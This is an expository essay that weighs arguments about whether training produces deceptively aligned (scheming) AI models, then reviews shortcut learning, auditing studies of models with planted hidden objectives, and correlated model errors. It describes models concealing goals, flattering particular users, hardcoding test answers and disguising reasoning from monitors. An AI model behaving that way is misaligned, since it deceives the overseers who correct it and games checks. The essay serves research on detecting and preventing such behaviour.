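The argument for scheming concerns a model that knows it is in training, unlike the agents in these games. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave the strongest version in a talk he posted as evhub (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and he calls the problem deceptive alignment.

Hubinger assumes that training has gone extremely well. The developers have found the situations in which the model would misbehave and have trained it on them, so it fully understands what they want and always does it. The training data then cannot distinguish between models with different reasons for behaving well, and the outcome depends on the inductive bias. He compares three kinds of model:

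- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal written into it in full.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that goal, such as "do what these people want", and works out the details from its knowledge of the world.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal. It behaves well in training because training would otherwise change it, and it would then be less able to pursue that goal later.

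His argument that training favours the deceptive model has three premises.

1. Among models that do equally well in training, training favours the simpler ones.
2. The models differ in complexity mainly because of their goals.
3. Almost any long-term goal would motivate scheming, including very simple ones, while an aligned model needs a particular goal that may be complex.

For the second premise, Hubinger divides a model into three parts:

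$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{optimiser}) + K(\text{goal}).$$

Here $K$ is the length of a description, the world model is what the system knows about the world, and the optimiser is whatever it uses to plan. He argues that all three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the goals differ. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want. A corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer to what they want, and making that pointer work in every case can be difficult. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a person hatched the egg. A schemer needs only a goal such as "gold coins over the long term". As the developers' wishes become more complex, the aligned models need longer descriptions, but the schemer does not.

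Hubinger measures the aligned models' disadvantage in bits. If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, a 10-bit disadvantage makes the aligned model about a thousand times less likely than the schemer. He thinks developers might overcome a gap of that size fairly easily, but that a gap of 10,000 bits could require them to redesign training completely. He says the size of the gap is unclear.

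This argument assumes that training produces much the same model whatever path it takes. Hubinger makes a separate argument for when the path matters. A model might first learn a rough short-term goal, such as collecting coins in the current game. If training extended this goal to collecting coins forever, a model that understood its situation would have a reason to do whatever training rewarded, and its performance would immediately improve. Hubinger thinks this change is easier than building an accurate pointer. Brown and Young found that early goals persist, which shows that an agent's earlier training can affect its final preferences. Their finding therefore fits this second argument better than the simplicity argument.

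### Does training favour simple goals?

The first premise is empty if "simple" just means "probable". Carlsmith finds it most plausible when "simple" means using fewer parameters, but he questions whether the evidence on simple functions extends to goals. A preference for simple functions may help a network predict the world because many patterns in the world are simple, but there is no comparable "true goal" that a preference for simple goals would help it find.

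Carlsmith also points out that the argument leads to an odd prediction about which goal a schemer would have. If training strongly favours simplicity and its path does not matter, the model should end up with the simplest long-term goal there is, whatever it trained on. If that goal were "maximise hydrogen", a model trained to collect gold coins would become a schemer with that goal, even if hydrogen had never come up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. The game experiments partly support his view, because their agents learned to run right, go to a corner or collect keys, all of which had helped them earn rewards.

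Goals that matter in training may become simpler for the model to pursue, but this should also apply to the developers' own goal, which matters a great deal in training. Carlsmith adds that very strong selection for simplicity could remove the motive for scheming, because a model can't protect its goal by behaving well if training will keep simplifying that goal anyway.

### How many bits a simple goal saves

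Even if training favours simple goals, a schemer's goal may be only slightly simpler than an aligned one. Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a complex human concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

The saving should be much smaller than this, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to represent what its developers want in order to provide it. Robert Kirk makes the same point in a comment on Hubinger's post. If a schemer's world model contains the full training objective, an aligned model can contain the same thing and simply point to it. The comparison is then between the complexity of pointing to a simple concept and that of pointing to a complicated one.

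Carlsmith is not convinced that some goals take much more information to specify than others, but he describes one way they could. In his example, a model stores its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first. "Pleasure" might be number 15, which takes 4 bits to write down, while "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, might be number 125,355, which takes 17. Aiming at wabi-sabi would therefore take 13 more bits. A schemer could have whichever suitable goal comes earliest in the list, while an aligned model would have to use the developers' goal, wherever it is.

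To put a limit on the difference, Carlsmith supposes that the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a thousand trillion, so 50 bits are enough to give each one a different label. If each bit takes one parameter and the aligned goal is about as hard to point at as the average concept, choosing a schemer's goal instead saves at most 50 parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

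Whether a saving as small as Carlsmith's estimate matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If simplicity helps only by leaving parameters free for other work, saving 50 parameters is negligible. But if each extra bit halves a model's probability, a 50-bit saving makes the schemer about $10^{15}$ times as likely. The experiments with random parameter settings found that probability falls steeply as complexity rises, but they tested functions in tiny networks, not the goals of large ones.

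Even slightly worse performance in training can also cancel a schemer's 50-bit simplicity advantage. In the description-length calculation with a million examples, an average loss 0.00005 bits higher per example cancels the 50 bits. Hubinger's argument avoids this by assuming that every kind of model performs perfectly in training.

The developers' goal might also be simple. Carlsmith notes that a system could be trained just to collect gold coins in the current game, or to predict the next word. Hubinger and others later suggested that minimising prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. The third premise is therefore strongest when developers want something like "act in accordance with human values", and it also depends on the pointer to that goal being long.

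### What else a schemer needs

The second premise treats everything apart from the goal as equal. But a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its own goal, and when it would be safe to stop. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning might need extra parameters. Even a few hundred would outweigh the 50 that the simpler goal saves.

Hubinger answers that a schemer needs more computation but not a longer description. Its goal does not have to include what the developers want, because the schemer can work that out each time from what it knows about the world. The schemer already needs general planning ability, and scheming is one more use of that ability. This is plausible for a model that can already plan in many situations, but less so for one whose planning ability consists of separate habits for separate tasks.

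If schemers need more computation, a preference for fast models would make them less likely. Hubinger agrees but does not think developers can rely on this. He refers to an experiment in which researchers trained language models of different sizes to translate. The models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. Developers who selected the smallest model that fitted their data would therefore get one that does poorly on new data.

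Kirk doubts that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is as easy as Hubinger suggests. The model must already be able to plan over long periods, and some of what it learns to do makes sense only within a task. For example, a tendency to start wrapping up when a task is nearly over has no obvious long-term version.

A more basic objection is that a model may not have a separate goal at all. Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that keeping goals separate from the machinery that pursues them is inefficient, because the machinery must be able to serve any possible goal. Training a whole network for particular tasks usually works better. They regard goals mainly as a way for people to summarise behaviour. The coin agent is a small example of the difficulty, since its actor and critic had learned different things.

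Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit goal inside a system need not determine what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough proposals, the planner might choose a plan to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It would be exploiting a flaw in the classifier rather than searching for clever ways to prevent lawsuits. The example shows that a system may contain an objective without pursuing it flexibly. But it covers only one simple design, and developers also train agents directly to pursue goals over many steps.

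### A sudden change of behaviour

The three-part sum also leaves out the behaviour itself. A schemer that acted on its own goal would behave well for a long time and then change abruptly, perhaps because of a subtle sign that it was no longer being tested. Belrose and Pope point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. Such a switch is complex by that measure. They add that deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallow ones, which might make long chains of conditional reasoning hard to implement.

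The disagreement is partly about which measure of simplicity to use. A rule such as "behave well until there is a chance to take over" has a short description but produces an abrupt change in behavior. Parity and modular addition also combine short descriptions with abrupt changes. Parity is hard for networks to learn, but they can learn modular addition after a long delay. The objection is therefore a reason to think that scheming would be hard to learn in training, but it doesn't show that scheming could not happen.

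One reply in the discussion of the essay is that the argument concerns models that can already deceive and make long-term plans, so training must have overcome any bias against those abilities before the question of scheming arises. But a model can have an ability without using it for a hidden goal. For example, a model might be able to write a convincing lie for a character in a story and still need further training before it would deceive its developers whenever that helped it.

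### Counting functions or algorithms

Hubinger also argues by counting. A model can have exactly the developers' goal in essentially one way and can point to that goal in somewhat more ways, but a huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming. If training picks from all the models that behave well, it will probably pick a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. In one of their examples, a network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost all these functions give wrong answers to nearly every problem outside the training set. A network that picked one at random would have no realistic chance of learning addition, yet networks trained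 on this task get unseen sums right.

Networks can also represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training by gradient descent avoided these bad solutions and found a network that scored 98.5%, even though they were often close to it in parameter space.

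Belrose and Pope conclude that nobody should treat all possibilities as equally likely just because there is no obvious reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a probability of 50%.

Hubinger responds that one should count algorithms, not functions. Suppose a network has 20,000 bits of storage. A table of answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,200 bits and leaves 5,800 free. A rule for addition, which is the good solution, might take 500 bits and leave 19,500 free. The free bits can take any values, so there are $2^{13{,}700}$ times as many ways to store the rule as the table. This invented network is much simpler than a real one, but the experiments with random parameter settings found the same kind of imbalance.

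This rebuts both the parallel argument and Belrose and Pope's version based on simplicity, in which an overfitted network is simpler because it can give the same answer to everything outside its training data. Such a network would still have to store the training answers, which for addition take up more room than the rule. When applied to goals, the new count favours schemers if their goals leave more bits free.

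But counting then adds nothing to the argument about simplicity. A schemer is favoured only if its whole algorithm, including whatever it needs to plan its deception, has a shorter description. The number of possible goals no longer matters by itself, because many complicated goals can have less total weight than a single simple one. It is also unclear how to divide a neural network into an algorithm and free bits, since one parameter may contribute to many calculations.

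The coin game came up in the same discussion because it suggests that training does not pick at random from all the rules that fit. When the coin was sometimes moved during training, countless strange rules would have fitted the levels, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. The reply was that the coin agent could not have schemed, whereas a model that understood its training and wanted to pass would go for the coin on every level, whatever its real goal was.

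### Beyond the coin game

With this reply, the argument for scheming goes beyond the experiments by suggesting that goal misgeneralisation could continue even with very good training data. The coin agent went wrong because its training levels did not distinguish between two goals, and the researchers largely fixed it by adding levels that did. There might be no such level for a schemer, because it would work out what the developers wanted and do it.

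The argument does much less to show that this is likely. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. In the discussion of his post, Hubinger gave rough figures of 70% if developers kept scaling up language models indefinitely and 90% if they did the same with reinforcement learning in complex environments. These numbers also reflect his argument about the path of training, and he asked readers not to take them too seriously. Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small.

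The experiments on coins and mazes can't settle which of these views is right. They show that agents can learn wrong goals that are easy for them to learn, but not that description length determines which goals are easy. The argument for scheming depends on that link, and on the advantage of a simpler goal outweighing the disadvantage of the extra reasoning. Researchers could test part of this in a model that already understands two concepts, one much more complicated than the other. They could train copies of the model to pursue each concept and compare how many examples the copies need. If the numbers were nearly equal, a schemer's simpler goal would give it little advantage.

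## Why tests miss shortcuts, and what finds or removes them

A "hidden" shortcut can be one that held-out accuracy doesn't reveal, one that the developers don't know about, or one that the model conceals on purpose, as a scheming model would conceal its goal. Most of the shortcuts described so far stayed hidden without any such concealment. In Waterbirds, the average score barely showed that the network relied on the background, but the researchers knew to look because they had planted the cue. Anyone talking to the flattering version of GPT-4o could see the flattery, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

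Held-out examples contain the same cues as the training data, so a shortcut that fails in 0.1% of cases lowers the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. A random test set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no such case.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random seed. On held-out ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

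A larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images did better on both tests, but its scores still varied from version to version. Across 30 versions, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

Pixelation tests general robustness, but another of their experiments tested a specific shortcut. The task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to in sentences that mention someone's profession. The grammar is enough to find the answer, but a model can also guess from stereotypes, for instance that a nurse is a woman. The researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. To measure reliance on stereotypes, the researchers correlated each model's preferences with the share of women in each profession,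 and the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models relied on stereotypes about as much as less accurate ones, so a good score did not require relying on them more.

The same thing happened with a model designed to detect diabetic eye disease in clinics. Ten versions of the model varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. When the researchers compared predicted risks with actual rates of disease for two of the versions, the results were nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

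A stress test result therefore applies to one trained model, and a developer who retrains with a new seed has to run the test again. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, scores on HANS, a test in which the words shared by the two sentences are misleading, were almost unrelated to scores on tests with spelling mistakes or added negations.

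### Changing one cue at a time

Stress tests can break the link between a cue and the answer in several ways. Researchers can score each group of examples separately, as with the four pairings in Waterbirds, or test the model on data from elsewhere, like the X-rays from Indiana. They can also edit only one feature of an example, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the lettering on X-rays. Edits give the best evidence about what causes the model's answers, but researchers first have to decide what to edit.

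*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that decision for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the word "never" appearing in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. The procedure keeps a pattern only if it correlates with the same label in two separate parts of the data.

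An association in the data does not show that a trained model uses the pattern. To test this, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning relevant to the task. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the right answer is unchanged. If $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the edited text and $y$ the label that goes with the pattern, the effect is

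$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

A value of −0.15 means removing the pattern lowers the probability of that label by 15 percentage points. The procedure counts a pattern as used if the average drop is statistically reliable and larger than 3 points.

UNMASK selected ten patterns in sentence pairs. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Sentence pairs with this pattern had ten times the odds of being contradictory, yet neither model relied on it. The procedure also tested 13 word patterns in reviews, where the task was to recognise positive or negative sentiment. It found that BERT relied on none of them separately from the sentiment they expressed, although all 13 would have looked suspect from word statistics alone.

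The method can't find cues, such as tone or topic, that don't fit into a line of code. An edit may also remove several patterns from a sentence at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. Edits can accidentally change the meaning too, although people who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 preserved the right answer.

The first half of the procedure can run before anyone trains a model. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to comparisons of chatbot responses like those used for reward models. In one category, the strongest patterns mostly concerned the length and formatting of the rejected responses. They did not test whether any reward model had learned these patterns.

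### Looking inside a model

Interpretability research studies how a model reaches its outputs by examining its internal activity. It matters most for active concealment, because a model that recognises a test could behave well during it. Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that interpretability could in theory avoid this problem, since deceptive and honest behaviour should involve different internal computations.

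Each technique has limits. A probe can detect only a concept that researchers have chosen and collected examples of. A sparse autoencoder requires no such choice, but someone has to interpret the features it finds, and a chatbot has many innocent features related to what its users believe. Finding a feature also does not show that it affects the output. To test that, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. According to the report, interpretability is very far from providing the confidence needed to approve a model for release, and a complete inventory of a model's features, which could rule out dangerous ones, is probably out of reach with current techniques.

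A simpler method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In experiments from the same report, agents that exploited flaws in their tasks often wrote that they were doing so, and a monitor that read their reasoning caught them far more often than one that saw only their actions. But written reasoning does not always match the computation behind an answer, and penalising suspicious reasoning can lead a model to disguise it.

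### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well an investigation works by planting something for it to find. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and others trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its responses were scored and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the team that failed had no access to the training data. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that an outside auditor who sees only the finished model has a much harder job.

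People who know the answer can't repeat such an exercise, so researchers have also given it to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to stick to its early hypotheses, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

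Sheshadri and colleagues extended the exercise to 56 models made from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing references about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that showed it and in others with documents that described it, then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The table gives its average success rate with ordinary chat and with one additional tool.

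| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues varied raw texts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with varied prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| The model must start its replies with words chosen by a helper | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

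The model praised everything that researchers from the AI company Anthropic showed it but treated other people normally. Chatting with the model seldom revealed this, but having it write the user's side of a conversation did. The users it invented often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated Anthropic employees. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

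Interpretability tools helped less. For a model biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from one attempt in 16 to eight, but two of the helper-based tools raised it to 15. The agent also struggled to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

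Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real shortcuts could be even harder to find, because the narrow fine-tuning used to plant these behaviours changes a small, recognisable part of a model. A real auditor also wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Every model in this collection had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model.

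### Repairing a trained model

Once developers know a cue, the most direct remedy is to add examples in which it is misleading. Another is to give the rare examples more weight. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to lower the loss of whichever group had the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The method improved accuracy on the worst pairing of bird and background, but it requires a group label for every training image. Some variants avoid the labels by giving more weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use one of these to train BERT to recognise toxic comments, because the first model made errors on only about 3% of examples. A shortcut that works on the entire training set would leave no errors to learn from.

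Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation. Developers leave the rest of the network unchanged and fit a new last layer on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. This works if the network already computes the intended features but gives them too little weight. Ravuru and Srivastava tried it with groups defined by the patterns UNMASK had found. On toxic comments, BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study with groups labelled by hand reached 70.1%.

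The same method did not help with sentence pairs. It lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points without making it more robust, perhaps because a new final layer cannot separate patterns that are spread across several classes. Combining the main model with a simple model trained only on the suspected patterns worked better. The two are combined so that the main model gains little from examples the patterns already explain. With additional weighting, this raised accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Erasing the patterns from BERT's internal activity did much worse, lowering ordinary accuracy by about 15 points.

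Some repairs also reduce one kind of error but increase another, so whether they help depends on which error matters more. On toxic comments, the combined-model method made BERT less likely to flag harmless remarks that mentioned a minority when the method used UNMASK's patterns rather than lists of telltale words. But BERT also missed more of the toxic remarks about each of the eight groups tested.

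Changing the activation function can also change which cue a network prefers. This helps only if the network then prefers the intended cue, and someone has to check that.

### Training agents on their worst levels

For agents, the counterpart of a rare group is a level where the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour, such as a maze where the cheese is not in its usual corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls these distinguishing levels. Ordinary training maximises the average reward. If an agent can earn at most 1 per level and only 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent.

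Their alternative uses regret, the gap between what an agent earns on a level and the most that any agent could earn there:

$$G(\pi; m) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; m) - V(\pi; m).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $m$ is the level, and $V$ is the expected reward. Training then aims for

$$\min_\pi \max_m G(\pi; m).$$

An adversary searches for the levels where the agent has the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from its usual place, so it would keep training on such levels until its behavior changed.

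Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within $\epsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is also within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mix of levels in the space. This is because, in their basic setting, the agent can see the whole level, so a perfect policy would have zero regret on every level. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that optimum has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every level, however rare the level was in the original training mix.

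The guarantee holds only if developers can train on distinguishing levels, the reward correctly favours the intended goal on those levels, and training gets close to the optimum, which existing methods do not always achieve. Developers do not have to know the substitute goal or identify the distinguishing levels in advance.

The researchers tested this in three maze games. For ordinary training to produce the intended behaviour, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing levels in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in the coin game, so no single percentage is safe for every task. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. When the most advanced of these methods was given the exact maximum reward for each level, it did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down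 to 0.001%.

Developers of realistic agents seldom know exactly what the best possible result on a level is, so the researchers also estimated it from the best result the agent had achieved there. In the game of keys and chests, agents rarely did well by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimates for those levels were too low and the adversary did not select them often enough. The most advanced method then did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, unless the adversary could create some by editing other levels.

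The guarantee would not cover a schemer of the kind Hubinger describes, because no level available for training would be distinguishing.

### Remedies that fail or make matters worse

Shah and colleagues, whose networks used one easy feature and ignored 49 others, also report that ensembles and adversarial training can fail to correct this. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. This helps if they make different mistakes, but here they all relied on the same feature. Adversarial training adds examples with small changes chosen to cause errors. A network can learn to withstand those changes while still using only the easy feature.

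Training against the signs of a fault can also leave the fault in place. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to admit to their planted behaviours still showed those behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did. A developer who penalised a chatbot for describing a bad habit might likewise fail to remove the habit.

Consistency training has more mixed effects. It trains a model to respond similarly to related prompts, or to give consistent answers across several attempts, often using the model's own outputs as targets. Developers like it because it needs few human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of it on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to have one of four faults: reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task), emergent misalignment, sycophancy,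 or reliance on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews.

Their sycophantic models had learned something much like a shortcut. In the training examples, users always gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the model confirmed it. A model could fit these examples equally well by agreeing with the user or by checking the arithmetic. When users later gave wrong answers, the models often confirmed those too.

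One version of consistency training makes a model's internal activity the same whether or not the prompt contains a biasing cue. On average, it reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17, but increased sycophancy by 19. This is probably because a model that is already sycophantic also gives sycophantic responses to prompts without the cue, and training copies those responses. Earlier work applied the same method to models that already behaved well, and it reinforced their good behaviour.

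Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one attempt to the next and strengthens stable ones. To check this, they compared how two models of different sizes responded to the same prompts. The responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. By this reasoning, consistency training could strengthen a shortcut that works reliably across many wordings. The direct evidence is weaker. For the planted feature in the restaurant reviews, the five versions of consistency training that train a model on its own selected or revised responses helped in about half of the runs and made things worse in the other half.

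The increase in sycophancy may not carry over to finished chatbots. Across the versions based on a model's own responses, the increase averaged about 20 percentage points for base Llama models but was close to zero for those already trained to follow instructions. The experiments also used deliberately damaged models and did not include scheming. Still, they show that developers can't assume consistency training is harmless and should retest a model afterwards.

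### When nobody suspects the cue

Most of these remedies add information that the original data lacked, such as group labels, balanced examples or levels on which two goals conflict. Such information is needed when two rules fit the training data equally well, so somebody has to suspect the cue or have examples in which it fails. Developers can guess many cues from experience, but the ones the hospital networks picked up, the style of lettering and the type of scanner, were harder to guess.

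Automated searches reduce this problem. On the toxic comments, a simple search for the words most strongly linked to toxicity produced ten insults and none of the eight identity groups that people had labelled in the data. UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight without seeing those labels, but it missed men and women. The researchers could check the search against the labels, but developers with a new dataset would not know what it had missed.

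In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tried to correct errors without identifying the cue. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patients had any of 16 diseases. Changing only the stated gender, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, changed the model's answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

Their method converts the activity at each layer of the model into a provisional answer and tracks how the preference for "yes" or "no" changes from layer to layer. If an early preference grows clearly stronger in later layers, the method reinforces it. If an early "yes" does not grow much stronger, it pushes the answer toward "no". If the early and late layers disagree, it leaves the answer unchanged. The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Asking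 the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong.

For hypertension, the disease with the most changed answers, the share of answers that depended on the stated gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but that is still far too high for a clinic. Sakib and colleagues also needed records with known diagnoses to choose how strongly to correct the answers. They could measure the remaining reliance on gender only because they already suspected that cue. The same correction might reduce errors from a cue that nobody had thought to test, without anyone learning what caused the errors or how many remained.

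## How one learned rule could do harm on a large scale

An undetected shortcut may do little harm if few people use the model, or if someone checks its answers before acting on them. The harm becomes large when many people use the model, its wrong answers take effect without a serious check, and developers are slow to find the fault or can't easily undo it. The harm also depends on whether the errors keep affecting the same people.

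Suppose a model makes $N$ decisions a day, a shortcut makes a share $e$ of them wrong, and a share $a$ of the wrong ones take effect. If the fault lasts $T$ days, the number of harmful errors is

$$N \times e \times a \times T.$$

If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day, its shortcut fails in 0.1% of them, and half of those errors take effect, it causes 50 harmful errors a day. That adds up to 150 if the fault lasts three days and 15,000 if it lasts 300 days. Real faults also vary widely in how long they last. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing the release, but more than 100 organisations still used the first Epic sepsis model three years after Epic released a replacement. The same calculation applies when a model is trained to predict the wrong target, as with the algorithm that predicted health-care costs.

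### Ten lenders

Correlated failure means that many users or institutions suffer the same error because they rely on the same or similar models. It doesn't necessarily change the total number of errors, but it changes who is affected by them. Suppose a million people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 5% of them. The table compares lenders whose errors are independent with lenders that all use one model.

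| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People with at least one rejection | about 401,000 | 50,000 |
| People with ten rejections | almost certainly none | 50,000 |

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same applicant is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model, the chance is 5%. If half of each lender's errors came from a shared rule and the rest were independent, all ten would still wrongly reject about 2.5% of applicants.

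Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. One practical reason for it, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations have the resources to build their own systems. In hiring, for example, one vendor can end up screening applicants for many large employers.

### The same applicants, rejected again

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Employers were unlikely to look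 at applicants the model did not recommend.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if rejections had been independent and equally likely for every position, about 3% of these people would have been rejected every time. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of people rejected every time was higher than that baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

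This is partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so different models that gave those results similar weight would reach similar decisions. Some employers also shared a model, although few people applied to two employers with the same one.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment's designers made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers would often reject the same weak applicants even without a shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and did not know whom the employers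 finally hired.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people do not apply everywhere. When the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study identifies no particular rule that the models learned, so it is evidence of correlated decisions but not of a shared shortcut.

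*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) audited commercial image, speech and text systems and found a similar pattern on eleven datasets. For each kind of data, the three systems tested all failed on the same examples more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Part of this overlap would occur even in unrelated systems, because some examples are harder than others.

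### Mistakes that language models share

If separately built language models made different mistakes, employers or lenders could reduce the risk by choosing different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

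Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A shared shortcut could cause this, but there are less worrying explanations. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models may choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also have this effect, because good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

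Newer results in particular fields are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

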